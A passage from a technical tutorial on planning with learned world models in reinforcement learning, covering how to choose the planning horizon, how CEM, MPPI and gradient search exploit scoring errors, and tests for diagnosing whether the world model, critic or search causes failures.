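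The average doesn't require extra simulation, since one rollout of H steps contains all the shorter ones. The planner only has to apply the critic at every step. Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer this to adjusting H because λ can take any value between 0 and 1, while H must be a whole number, and because an average of several estimates varies less than a single one. They start with a high λ and lower it as the critic improves. In simulated tasks where the planner's model was deliberately wrong, for instance about the masses of a cart and pole, their method performed about as well as planning with the correct model.

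The learned estimate of model error from the last section can also set the horizon separately for each state. For example, a robot could simulate many steps in an open corridor and few near an obstacle. Setting the horizon this way made policy learning considerably more efficient in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error*. Like a critic, the estimate is least reliable in states unlike those in the data.

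### A procedure for choosing H

The bounds are too loose to determine how many steps to simulate, and they depend on worst-case errors that nobody can measure in a large environment. They still show what to compare, so one can choose the number of steps by running a few tests.

1. Find the shortest horizon that could work. Without a critic, some rollouts must reach the target or a subgoal. With a critic, the end states of good and bad plans should differ in value by more than the critic's typical error. In the door-and-wall example, the difference is 0.60 after one step and 1.82 after three.
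2. Set an upper limit from the time available for each decision. Treat horizons beyond the length of the model's training rollouts with suspicion, but test a few, since Alrasheed and colleagues' model still worked at six times that length.
3. Test five or six horizons in the real environment or the best available simulator, with the trained networks fixed. Use the same starting states for all of them and several training runs. Include H = 1 and the actor on its own, which show whether simulation helps at all.
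4. Repeat the test with more candidates at the longer horizons. If returns recover, the search was too thin. If they don't and an exact simulator is available, use it in place of the world model. A recovery then points to prediction error, while a continued loss points to the score or the search.
5. Choose the shortest horizon whose return is within the noise of the best one. Confirm it on new runs, because the highest of several noisy results is usually too high.
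6. If the planner also collects training data, retrain with the chosen horizon and test the neighbouring ones again. Repeat this when the critic or model has improved substantially. A better critic favours a shorter horizon, and a better model favours a longer one.

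## Searching for the best-scoring plan, and how search finds the errors

Even with the horizon fixed, the planner can't score every possible plan. At H = 3, the six-motor robot's plan has 18 numbers, and allowing just ten settings for each would make 10^18 plans. Planners therefore score a sample of plans and search near the best ones, or use the score's gradient to improve a plan. Both methods look for high scores, which a plan can get because it is good or because its score is too high.

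### How planners search

The cross-entropy method (CEM) repeatedly narrows a probability distribution over plans. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) used the CEM settings below with two kinds of latent world model.

1. Start from a normal distribution over action sequences, with a mean and a spread for every action at every step.
2. Draw 300 candidate plans from it.
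3. Run each candidate through the world model and compute its score.
4. Keep the 30 best, known as elites, and set the mean and spread to theirs.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds.
6. Execute the beginning of the final mean plan, then replan.

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) gives better plans more weight instead of treating all elites alike. Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, drive a simulated car with this version:

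1. Take the mean plan from the previous search and shift it by one step.
2. Draw 128 candidates around it. Add the plan that a learned driving policy proposes and six noisy copies of that plan.
3. Score each candidate by its discounted reward plus terminal value, minus a penalty for predicted collisions.
4. Keep the best 16 and weight each in proportion to exp(κ × score), with κ = 0.25.
5. Move the mean to the weighted average of these plans and adjust the spread to match. Go back to step 2 once.
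6. Execute the first action of the mean plan.

κ sets how strongly the planner favors high-scoring plans. If three plans score 10, 8 and 2, their weights at κ = 0.25 are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. At κ = 2.5, the top-scoring plan has a weight of 0.99. Many papers write κ as 1/λ and call λ the temperature, so a lower temperature means a stronger preference for high-scoring plans.

Both methods execute an average of good plans, which can itself be a bad plan, as when the actor drove into the post between two good routes. Scoring the average as one more candidate guards against this.

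Because the world model and critic are neural networks, gradient search can compute how the score changes with every action in a plan, then shift all the actions slightly in the direction that raises the score. This scales better than sampling when a plan contains many numbers, but it finds only the nearest peak in the score, so planners usually run it from many starting points.

Learned proposals shift most of the work to training. A network learns from recorded behaviour to generate whole plans that suit the current state and goal, and the planner only chooses among them. TD-MPC adds its actor's proposals to the sampled candidates.

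### Two ranking errors when outcomes are random

In a random environment, a planner can rank plans wrongly even if its world model has every probability right.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal through one of two doors. Each day exactly one door is open, with either equally likely, and the robot can't see which until it reaches the corridor. The trip takes 6 steps if the robot tries the open door first and 20 if it tries the closed one first. A detour that avoids both doors takes 10. With the usual reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.9, these trips have discounted returns of −4.69, −8.78 and −6.51.

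A candidate plan is a fixed list of actions, so a plan through the corridor must fix the choice of door in advance. Its score is the average of −4.69 and −8.78, or −6.73, so the planner ranks the detour higher. But a robot that replans would look before choosing a door and always get −4.69. The planner undervalues the corridor because it averages each fixed plan's score over the possible cases before picking the best plan, while the robot can pick the best door in each case.

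If the rollout ends in the corridor, the critic's value covers the choice that follows. An exact critic for a policy that looks before choosing then gives the corridor plan its correct score of −4.69. Simulating further can therefore lead the planner to select a worse plan, even when the world model and critic are both perfect. A planner can avoid this error by branching on each possible outcome and choosing later actions separately in each branch, but the number of branches grows exponentially with the horizon.

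The opposite error is to credit a plan for a lucky outcome. *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. The first leads to a reward of 10 or −10 and the second to 6 or 4, with equal chances in each case. Some planners generate actions and outcomes together as one sequence, then keep the sequence with the highest return. They choose the first action because its best outcome is 10, although its average reward is 0 and the second action's is 5.

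Averaging over several simulated futures helps less than one might expect. Suppose 50 of the candidates begin with the gamble, and the planner averages each one's score over its own five futures. There is an 80 percent chance that at least one of the 50 scores 10 in all five futures and so beats every safe plan. If the planner instead scores all candidates on the same five futures, the gamble can win only when at least four of those futures are lucky, which has a probability of 19 percent.

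Villaflor and colleagues instead train separate models of the agent's behaviour and the environment's response. Their driving planner simulates each behaviour against several responses and picks the behaviour with the best worst case. The planner rejects the gamble, but it would also choose the safe action over one that leads to 20 or 3.

### Why the winning plan disappoints

Choosing the highest-scoring plan also favors plans whose errors raise their scores. Suppose 100 candidates have true values drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score adds an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average, so the winner's expected score is 2.51 × √2 = 3.55. True value and error contribute equally to the variation in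 scores, so half of that expected score is error, and the winner's expected true value is 1.77.

| Candidates | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The score is unbiased for every candidate before the planner chooses, but Qu and colleagues prove that such a score still overrates the chosen plan on average, by at least the expected loss from not choosing the best one. With 100 candidates, the score overrates the chosen plan by 1.77, and the loss is 0.74.

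They also bound the loss in each single case. If e is the score minus the true value, then

loss ≤ e(chosen plan) − e(best plan),

because the chosen plan scored at least as high as the best one. An error shared by all candidates cancels here, so, as with the critic, it changes no ranking.

Shared errors are common in practice. Lu and colleagues executed 128 of CEM's final candidates from each of several hundred simulated states to compare each predicted outcome with the real one. Between 35 and 83 percent of the variation in the score's error, depending on the model and task, came from a constant shared by all candidates in a state. Further training can remove such errors without improving the planner's choices overall. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, further training cut prediction error by 23 percent and changed 80 percent of the planner's choices, but 13 percent of the choices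 got better and 16 percent got worse.

In the table, adding candidates still leads to a better plan, although the winner's score overstates its true value by more. Adding candidates stops helping when they resemble each other, as they do after several rounds of CEM. If their true values have a standard deviation of 0.2 instead of 1, the best of 100 has a true value of 0.50, but the one with the highest score, 2.56, has a true value of only 0.10. Lu and colleagues likewise found that choosing by predicted outcomes stopped improving as they added candidates, while choosing by the real outcomes kept improving.

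More search can make the result worse if large errors are rare. Suppose one plan in 100 is worth −2 but scores far above all others. A sample of 10 candidates has a 10 percent chance of containing such a plan, a sample of 100 has a 63 percent chance, and a sample of 1,000 almost certainly contains one.

### Searching harder on a learned reward

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) measured this effect in simulated robots. Its MPPI planner draws 256 candidates around the actions of a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. It scores them with a reward network trained on judgments about which of two recorded clips is better. In the main experiments the planner used the simulator itself as its world model, so prediction errors couldn't cause failures. Gentle search uses a temperature of 3, and hard search uses 0.01. The figures are true returns.

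| Task | Reward used for planning | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running (HalfCheetah) | True reward | 884 | 980 |
| | Learned from people's judgments | 480 | 262 |
| Opening a drawer | Learned from 500 synthetic judgments | 707 | 504 |
| | Learned from 2,000 synthetic judgments | 899 | 948 |
| Sliding a plate | Learned from 500 synthetic judgments | 950 | 436 |
| | Learned from 2,000 synthetic judgments | 977 | 319 |

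With 300 human judgments, the gentlest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but searches at each temperature of 0.1 or below failed to open it in any of their 20 runs. The reward networks had matched 75 to 97 percent of held-out judgments, but this accuracy did not prevent the failures. Increasing the number of judgments to 1,200 made hard search safe on the drawer task but not on the plate task.

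On Hopper, the one-legged robot, hard search lowered the return from 575 to 396 even with the true reward. The planner simulated 20 steps without a critic, and the robot often fell after those steps. The failure came from leaving out the terminal value, not from an error in the reward.

Bakshi and Bose also derive how much a planner risks by searching harder. Suppose it picks at random among the k best-scoring of N candidates, and let σ be the standard deviation of the score's error across all N. The true gain over an average candidate is then at least

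predicted gain − σ √(N/k − 1).

For example, suppose 100 candidates have scores with a standard deviation of 1, and σ = 0.5. Choosing the single best gives a predicted gain of about 2.5, but the second term is 5.0, so the plan could be 2.5 worse than average. Picking among the best 25 gives a predicted gain of about 1.27 and a guaranteed gain of about 0.4. If σ is as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no weighting of the candidates guarantees any gain. These are worst cases, in which the errors fall on exactly the plans that the planner favours.

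### Ninety steps of gradient search

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, tracked a gradient search in H-JEPA, a system with world models on three time scales. Its upper levels set subgoals and the lowest chooses motor commands. The planner refines each candidate plan with up to 90 gradient steps. The task was AntMaze, in which a four-legged robot has to cross a maze. From 720 saved states, they executed the plans that the search had reached after 0, 10, 30 and 90 steps, and measured the squared latent distance between the resulting state and the current subgoal.

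The robot's executed error was 25.3 before the search, 23.0 after 10 steps, 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. Nearly all the improvement came in the first 10 steps. The model's predicted error kept falling throughout, reaching 6.7 after 90 steps, and the gap between the two errors grew from 8.6 to 16.7.

This happens because gradient search follows the slope of the predicted error. If the predicted error equals the true error minus some optimism, each gradient step both reduces the true error and increases the optimism. Even small errors can have steep slopes. For example, an error of 0.01 × sin(1000a) in the score of an action a never exceeds 0.01, so it hardly affects a comparison between two very different plans, but its slope reaches 10 and can largely determine the direction of the search.

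Liu and colleagues then tested whether the same frozen model could still rank plans. In each of 300 states they executed eight plans from each of three sources: separate gradient searches, recordings that began in similar states, and a network that proposes plans for the current subgoal.

| Source of the plans | Rank correlation of predicted and real error | Model picks the best of eight | Real error of the model's pick | Average optimism |
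|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recordings | 0.41 | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

Random choice would find the best plan 12.5 percent of the time, so the model ranked the optimised plans no better than chance. Part of the drop may be harmless, because the eight optimised plans may lead to similar outcomes and so be harder to rank. Similar outcomes can't explain the optimism of 17.4, though. Each plan was the highest-scoring result of a search from 100 starting points, so it was selected partly for the error in its score.

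The model ranked recorded plans most accurately, but the plans it picked from them performed worst. The recordings matched only the robot's current state, not the subgoal, and most led elsewhere. A planner needs candidates that the model can rank accurately and that include at least one good plan.

CriticJEPA gets such candidates from the proposal network, which learns from recorded movements by hindsight relabelling. "Critic" in the name refers to the world model's role in ranking plans, not to a learned value. The score is still a latent distance, so the experiment tests whether search exploits errors in the world model and the distance, but not in a terminal value.

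One version of CriticJEPA picks the best-scoring proposal. Another first improves every proposal with five gradient steps, under a penalty for moving away from the original. The table compares them with H-JEPA's search on three separately trained world models, with 450 attempts per method.

| Planner | Success | Computation per attempt (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|
| H-JEPA's gradient search | 67.6% | 131.0 |
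| One proposal, no choice | 44.7% | 0.25 |
| Best of many proposals | 78.7% | 1.62 |
| Fewer proposals, five gradient steps each | 89.1% | 5.11 |

Liu and colleagues varied only the number of gradient steps on one of the models. The success rate was 84.0 percent with no steps, 94.7 percent with two and 90.7 percent with twenty. Giving H-JEPA's search five times as many starting points at the lowest level left its success rate about the same (72 percent before, 70 percent after).

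The benefit of ranking depended on the task. On the cube-moving task, a single proposal already succeeded every time, so the world model could not raise the success rate. With two levels, the success rate of the version with gradient steps fell to 92.0 percent. On the task of pushing a T-shaped block with two levels, success rose from 43.3 percent with H-JEPA's search to 57.3 percent.

### A case where gradients did no extra harm

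Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, found no such difference between search methods. The task is to steer a simulated robot to a series of goals without touching hazards, after learning only from recordings. The score combines rewards over the rollout with a terminal value, as usual. Younger's method starts from a plan found by a small MPPI search. It then uses the networks' gradients to build a simpler problem around the current plan, solves that problem exactly, and repeats.

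For each executed plan, Younger compared the score with the discounted return that followed. All planners' scores were too high by about 2, a large error when reaching a goal earns a bonus of 1. With 10 simulated steps, the planners' average overestimates ranged only from 2.05 to 2.19. The overestimate for the gradient-based method with a sampled start was within the range of CEM and MPPI at 10 and 20 steps and 0.02 above it at 30 steps, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

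Younger attributes the common optimism to the critic, which learned to estimate the value of the better actions in the data instead of the average ones. Overrating all plans equally would do no harm, but the measurements cover only executed plans, so they don't show whether rejected plans were overrated as much. They also compare search methods only with each other, so the results would look the same if all the methods exploited the model to the same degree. CriticJEPA's comparison was with recorded plans and learned proposals, which no search had optimised.

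The two tasks also offered different opportunities for gradient-based search. Younger's robot has only two controls, and the method rejects any step that improves the score by less than a quarter of what the simpler problem predicted. The sampled start also seems to matter. Without it, the gradient-based method was the most optimistic planner at 20 and 30 steps. In the main comparison, 58 percent of the method's episodes ended in a violation without the sampled start, compared with 21 percent with it.

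### Exploitation as a reversed preference

A score can be too high without causing a wrong choice, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation by rankings. A world model is exploitable if some policy A is worth more than another policy B in the model but less in reality. The model that let the robot through the wall is exploitable because it ranks walking at the wall above walking to the door.

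The paper proves that such a pair exists for almost every imperfect model if the set of policies is rich enough. A set is rich enough if it contains some policy and all policies whose action probabilities differ slightly from that policy's. The exceptions are models that rank all policies in the set in their true order, and cases where all policies have the same value.

The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the policy's value in the model but lowers it in reality, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. If the set contains no such change, the two values always rise and fall together, and the paper shows that the model and reality must then rank all the policies in the same order. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets also contain enough policies for the proof to work.

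The theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the reversal may be tiny and may concern two policies that the agent would never choose. It also doesn't apply to a planner that compares a few hundred fixed plans, since a finite list may contain no reversed pair. But search keeps adding candidates where the score is high.

The definition follows one that Skalse and colleagues proposed for reward hacking in 2022, but uses two world models instead of two reward functions. Every case of exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking, which keeps the real environment and uses an invented reward for the states and actions that the worse policy visits more often. Some cases of reward hacking, however, have no counterpart in exploitation. If an agent earns reward for pressing the left button, wherever it is, a reward function that rewards the right button instead can make "always press right" look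 better, but no error about where the agent goes next can do so.

To limit the size of a reversal, the paper calls a model safe at tolerance ε if it never prefers A by more than ε while B is really better by more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let h = 1/(1−γ) be the effective horizon, and let δ be the largest total variation distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next state. The model then misjudges the value of any policy by at most

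B = h − h/(1 + (h−1)δ).

A reversal larger than ε in both directions is possible only if B exceeds ε. Solving B = ε for h gives the safe horizon,

h_safe = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

For δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, this is (2 + √400)/2 = 11, which corresponds to γ = 0.909. At γ = 0.99, reversals of almost 50 are possible with the same model, and no policy can be worth more than 100. The formula is exact in that some environment reaches the limit, but the deterministic model that is always a millimetre off has a safe horizon of only 1 + ε, because its δ is 1.

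The result limits 1/(1−γ), not the planning horizon H, because it is based on the values of both policies computed entirely inside the model over an infinite future. Simulating three steps instead of thirty makes no difference if the critic was also trained on the model's predictions, because its estimates then contain the same errors.

If the critic is trained on real data and is exact, model errors can enter the score only during the H simulated steps. The prediction first departs from reality at step t with a probability of at most δ(1−δ)^(t−1), and the score can then be wrong by at most γ^t h. For γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and H = 3, the sum over the simulated steps is 2.9, instead of almost 50. Any errors in the critic add to this, with a weight of γ^3, or about 0.97.

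### Keeping the search where the score is reliable

A world model is usually most accurate on plans like those in its training data, but CEM's first candidates look nothing like them. For a walking robot, they are unrelated random commands to every joint. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to translate between short action sequences and numerical codes. The codes follow the same normal distribution that CEM starts from, so a random code becomes a movement that resembles the training data and suits the robot's current state.

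With CEM unchanged, average success on goals 80 steps away rose from 42 to 62 percent over three world models and four tasks. The world model became more accurate on the planner's first candidates, where the error with ordinary actions had been several times larger than on recorded actions. Its accuracy on recorded actions did not improve. The gain in success disappeared when the researchers left out the part of the training that gives the codes this distribution.

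Refining the plans sometimes reduced the benefit. For goals 80 steps away in a two-room task, choosing the best of one round of candidates succeeded in 94 percent of attempts, while running CEM for several rounds succeeded in 69 percent. Later rounds can move the search into codes that were rare in training.

Liu and colleagues' anchor prevents such drift by penalising distance from the proposal. Bakshi and Bose instead limit the search by giving weight only to plans that score above a cutoff, in proportion to how far above it they are. They set the strength of the search from the estimated size of the score's error. This was the safest remedy they tested, but on the drawer and plate tasks it did worse than not searching at all, keeping only 86 to 94 percent of the imitating policy's return. On the running task, gentle search beat that policy by 480 to 412, even with the reward learned from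 people's judgments.

All these methods keep the planner close to recorded behaviour, so they can't find plans that are much better. Qu and colleagues add a trusted policy's plan to the candidates, so the top-scoring plan scores at least as high as the policy's, but it may still be worse. They therefore also train the world model on more varied data. In simulation, they use weak drivers and deliberate disturbances to cause failures, and an expert policy supplies the right action and value for every state along the way. The world model can then learn what bad plans lead to before the planner considers them.

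Pessimistic scores allow a wider search. Besides penalizing disagreement between critics or world models, a planner can average the scores of several models to cancel some of their errors. Lu and colleagues averaged the scores of three copies of a world model, trained from different random seeds, and added a penalty where the copies disagreed. They first put each copy's scores on a common scale so that none dominated the average. When the task was to push a T-shaped block, success rose from 89.6 to 92.0 percent, while a single model with three times as many candidates reached 89.3 percent. The method beat single models in six of nine planned comparisons, but it takes three times the computation and does not correct errors that all the copies share.

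A penalty can also favour the more dangerous plan. Qu and colleagues subtract up to 50 points for predicted collisions, using a network that learned from recorded crashes. Drivers brake hard when they are in danger, so such a network can learn that braking is a sign of a crash, and the planner would then avoid braking. During training, Qu and colleagues counter this by comparing each recorded drive with an imagined copy that brakes harder, and penalising the network whenever it rates the copy as riskier.

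## Testing whether the score can be trusted

When a planner fails, the cause may be its world model, its critic, or a search that never tried a good plan. A planner that succeeds can have the same faults, because frequent replanning makes up for many bad choices. The easiest test uses only plans the agent carries out anyway, so it makes sense to run it first.

### Splitting the gap between score and return

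The test compares a plan's score with the return that follows. The agent carries out all H actions of the chosen plan without replanning, then plans and acts as usual until discounting leaves the remaining rewards almost no weight. At γ = 0.9, the first 50 steps after the plan ends carry more than 99 percent of the total weight on rewards past the horizon, while at γ = 0.99 it takes about 460 steps to reach 99 percent.

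The agent passes through the real states s_0 to s_H, while the model imagined ŝ_0 to ŝ_H. If r̂ is the planner's reward function and V̂ its critic, the score minus the return equals

Σ_{k=0}^{H−1} γ^k [r̂(g, ŝ_k) − r(g, s_k)] + γ^H [V̂(ŝ_H) − V̂(s_H)] + γ^H [V̂(s_H) − V(s_H)].

The sum is the reward error along the path, the middle term is the error from applying the critic to the wrong state, and the last term is the critic's own error. The equation is exact because V̂(s_H) cancels. V is the value of the behaviour that actually follows, so here it is the planner's value, not the actor's. In a random environment, a single run gives only one sample of V, so the test needs an average over many runs.

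Suppose γ = 0.9, H = 3, and the model correctly predicts path rewards of −2.71. The critic gives −3 at the imagined end state and −5 at the real one, whose true value is −7. The score is −2.71 − 0.729 × 3 = −4.90, and the return is −2.71 − 0.729 × 7 = −7.81. The score is too high by 2.92, of which 1.46 comes from the model predicting the wrong end state and 1.46 from the critic overvaluing the real one.

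A second run in which the actor takes over at s_H splits the critic's part again, into the two errors that Ye and Elsheikh distinguish. If the actor's return from s_H is −8, the critic overrates the actor by 3, and the actor does worse than the planner by 1. These errors partly cancel, leaving the difference of 2. Further critic training could remove the critic's error about the actor and still make the estimate of the planner's value worse.

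The reward error also has two sources. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) separates the error caused by reading the wrong state from the reward model's own error. Applying r̂ to the real states shows which is larger.

*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* shows that a classifier can become less accurate when it is applied to imagined states. A fixed classifier's AUC fell from 0.85 on states based on real observations to 0.71 over 15 imagined steps. The AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Because the classifier stayed the same, the drop came from the model's predictions. Disagreement within an ensemble was not a useful warning sign, since its AUC for detecting obstacles was 0.52, close to chance.

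The gap can be large even when the planner chose well, because much of the error may be the same for every plan, as Lu and colleagues found, and the highest-scoring plan tends to have an inflated score anyway. If the gap is small, a rejected plan might still have been better, but the log contains no returns for rejected plans with which to check.

### Ranking plans from the same saved state

In a simulator, the tester can save the full state, execute one plan, restore the state and execute another. Suppose the planner in the example had rejected a second plan.

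| | Chosen plan | Rejected plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reward over the rollout | −2.71 | −2.71 |
| Critic at the imagined end state | −3.00 | −3.50 |
| Critic at the real end state | −5.00 | −3.60 |
| True value of the real end state | −7.00 | −4.00 |
| **Score** | **−4.90** | **−5.26** |
| **Return** | **−7.81** | **−5.63** |

The planner chose the worse plan. Applying the critic to the real end states would have given −6.36 and −5.33, which ranks the plans correctly. A perfect world model would therefore have corrected this choice, although the critic is still wrong about both plans.

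With more plans, the tester can compute the rank correlation between scores and returns, once with imagined end states and once with real ones. If the correlation is high only with real end states, the error comes from the world model. If it is low with both, the error comes from the critic, or from the distance that some planners use instead.

Min, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on LeWorldModel in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, using 64 starting states per task and 300 plans from each. They measured the correlation between latent distance to the goal and true physical error. Using real outcomes instead of predicted ones raised the correlation from 0.464 to 0.975 on Reacher and from 0.193 to 0.631 on PushT. On Cube both correlations were near zero, so better predictions would not have helped the planner there.

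They also found that correcting the largest part of the prediction error doesn't always improve the ranking most. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, most of the squared error was an offset shared by all the plans. In six of these 14, correcting only the errors that differed between plans improved the ranking more than correcting only the offset, even though it left more total error. In a separate experiment with LeWorldModel on PushT and Reacher, correcting the offset worked better.

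A constant offset in the predicted states can change the ranking of plans, even though a constant offset in the scores can't. Suppose two plans really end at −1 and 2 on a line, with the goal at 0. If the model shifts both by −1, it predicts that they end at −2 and 1, so the second plan wrongly looks closer to the goal.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, measured what following the score costs. For each starting state they took the true cost of the top-scored plan, the best plan and the average plan, and computed

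normalised regret = Σ (top-scored − best) / Σ (average − best),

summing over starting states. It is 0 for always choosing the best plan and 1 for choosing at random.

They tested JEPA-WM and DINO-WM, two latent world models with the same pretrained image encoder. On PointMaze, where a ball must roll through a maze, JEPA-WM's regret was 0.61 when plans were scored on predicted outcomes and 0.06 when they were scored on real ones. On PushT, its regret was 0.58 and 0.53, so the latent distance was the main problem there. Min and colleagues found a larger benefit from real outcomes on PushT, but they used different candidate plans and measured the whole ranking rather than the top choice.

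The test result also depends on which plans are tested. On PointMaze, regret was only 0.39 among the plans in the first round of the search. Plans in the last round are harder to rank because the search has already used the score to remove those that were easy to tell apart. Testing only random plans will therefore overestimate how well the score ranks the plans the planner finally chooses from.

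### Scoring a known solution

A planner may also fail because its search never tried a good plan. A tester who has a plan that works, such as a recorded demonstration, can score it to find out whether the search or the score is at fault. If the working plan scores higher than every candidate, the search is at fault, because the planner would have chosen that plan had the search found it. If some candidate scores at least as high, the score is at fault.

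*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to failed plans, then checked whether a search with four times as many candidates helped. Metaworld is a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and Wall is a task with two rooms and a door.

| Task and model | Failures due to search | Successes, usual search | Successes, larger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, DINO-WM | 29 of 34 | 62 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
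| PushT, JEPA-WM | 23 of 28 | 68 of 96 | 70 of 96 |
| Wall, DINO-WM | 19 of 25 | 39 of 64 | — |
| Metaworld, DINO-WM | 0 of 67 | 45 of 112 | 43 of 112 |
| Metaworld, JEPA-WM | 0 of 85 | 27 of 112 | 34 of 112 |

The larger search helped DINO-WM on PushT but not on Metaworld, as the test predicts. The rise for JEPA-WM on Metaworld doesn't fit that prediction, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). On Metaworld, the larger search found plans with better predicted outcomes in 108 of 112 tasks, but the real outcomes did not improve with them.

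To find out why the score failed on Metaworld, Jia and colleagues applied the same distance to the real outcomes. It separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.54 on predicted outcomes, so the failure came from the predictions rather than the distance.

The share of failures due to the score depends on the model as well as the task. On the same PushT task, it rose from 22 to 91 percent when Jia and colleagues rounded the numbers in DINO-WM's predictor to 4 bits.

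Another check is to compare plans chosen by the score with plans made without it. Averaging 30 similar recorded action sequences succeeded on 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks, while using the world model to choose one of the same 30 succeeded on at most 87. Much of the average's success came from how Jia and colleagues selected the recordings, which had to match the hand's goal position as well as its starting position. Without the goal position, averaging succeeded on only 13 tasks.

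The test applies only if the known solution can get a good score within H steps. In the official version of Metaworld, the goal is 100 steps away and the planner looks 30 steps ahead, so the first 30 steps of an expert's solution may not get a better distance score than a plan that never reaches the goal. A good critic should still rate those steps higher, so if the score includes a critic, a low score would be evidence against the critic or the model.

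### Replacing the world model with the simulator

One test uses the simulator instead of the world model to predict outcomes, while keeping the score, the horizon and the number of candidates the same. If success rises, prediction errors were part of the problem. If it doesn't, the fault is in the score or the search. When Alrasheed and colleagues made this change, distant targets remained almost as hard to reach, which suggested that their distance score was at fault.

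In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) made it with LeWorldModel. Success rose from 66.2 to 76.8 percent on Cube but fell from 87.7 to 85.5 percent on TwoRoom. In 86 of the 87 remaining failures on TwoRoom and 127 of the 139 on Cube, none of the recorded candidates would have reached the goal, so they attributed these failures to the search.

That conclusion also needs the known-solution test, because in CEM a misleading score can steer later rounds away from good plans. Gao and colleagues point out that when there was a successful candidate, the score almost always ranked one first. But in those cases 93 to 95 percent of candidates were successful, so a random choice would have done nearly as well. On Cube, Min and colleagues found near-zero correlations, which make the score a plausible cause.

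### Replacing the critic with real returns

To test the critic, the tester executes each candidate plan from the saved state, lets the planner continue from where the plan ends, and replaces the critic's estimate with the discounted return from that point. This gives three rankings of the same plans, based on the critic's estimates at the imagined end states, its estimates at the real end states, and the real returns. Differences between the first two rankings come from the world model, and differences between the last two come from the critic.

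This takes a lot of computation. With 100 candidates and 50 further steps for each, one saved state requires 5,000 real steps, and the planner must search at each one. A compromise that needs less computation is to let the actor continue from every end state and the planner only from the few that score highest.

The saved states should come from bad episodes as well as good ones, because testing the critic only on good episodes would make it look more accurate than it is. Spieler and Behnke found larger value errors in episodes with lower returns, whether the actor, a sampling planner or a gradient-based planner chose the actions.

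### Varying the search and the horizon separately

The tester can increase the number of candidates while keeping the horizon and all the networks fixed. If the return rises, the search was too small. If only the score rises, the search is finding errors in the score, as in the gradient search that Liu and colleagues tracked.

The next test varies the horizon, following the procedure for choosing H. If simulating further helps, the critic or distance was probably misleading the planner at the shorter horizon. If it helps only with the simulator, compounding error in the learned model is cancelling the benefit.

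Replanning also needs its own test. In the table, Zhang and Li's small search uses 5 rounds of 64 candidates, and their large search uses 30 rounds of 300. The figures are percentages of 144 episodes with JEPA-WM. Every column except the last is about the final candidates of a single search.

| Task and search | Some candidate succeeds | Top-scored succeeds | Random one succeeds | Success with replanning |
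|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 | 89.6 |
| PointMaze, large | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 91.0 |
| PushT, small | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| PushT, large | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 68.1 |

With replanning, the PointMaze planner succeeds about 90 percent of the time with either search. That success rate hides how often the small search found a good plan but the score ranked another one higher. On PushT, the small search rarely found a good plan. After a large search, the top-scored candidate does no better than a random one, because the earlier rounds have already removed most of the bad plans. The score was still useful there for guiding the search, though not for making the final choice.

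### When the state cannot be reset

A physical robot can't return to exactly the same state to try another plan, but a tester can still split the gap between score and return, because that takes only one execution. Using ordinary logs, the tester runs the world model on the actions the robot executed over any H steps and compares the resulting score with the recorded return. Since those actions come from several successive plans, this tests the model and critic but misses some of the optimism that comes from choosing the highest-scoring plan.

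When it is safe, the robot can test the ranking by sometimes tossing a coin to decide whether to carry out its top-scored plan or one from further down the list. If the top-scored and lower-scored plans have the same average return over many decisions, the score isn't helping to choose between them.

The ranking test that Alrasheed and colleagues used needs only recordings. It compares the recorded actions with 100 random alternatives, using an image from later in the same episode as the target. They counted a ranking as reliable if no more than 10 percent of the alternatives scored better than the recorded actions. On 2,958 recordings of a real robot arm, none of their models was reliable for targets more than five steps ahead, and some were unreliable even at one step. V-JEPA 2-AC, a released model trained on data from another robot, tended to score the recorded actions better than the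 alternatives at one step but was close to chance at ten.

This test is easy when the alternatives are random. In simulation, when the rollout was long enough to reach the target, models with any of the five encoders tested passed almost perfectly. Differences between the encoders showed up only when the alternatives differed slightly from the expert's actions. Passing the test on recordings is therefore weak evidence that a planner will choose well between two sensible plans, though failing it is a clear warning.

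### The step at which the planner scores a plan

Evaluations can also attribute a failure to the wrong part of the system. Many planners score a plan by its predicted state at step H but execute only the first K actions before replanning, so they may never reach the state they scored.

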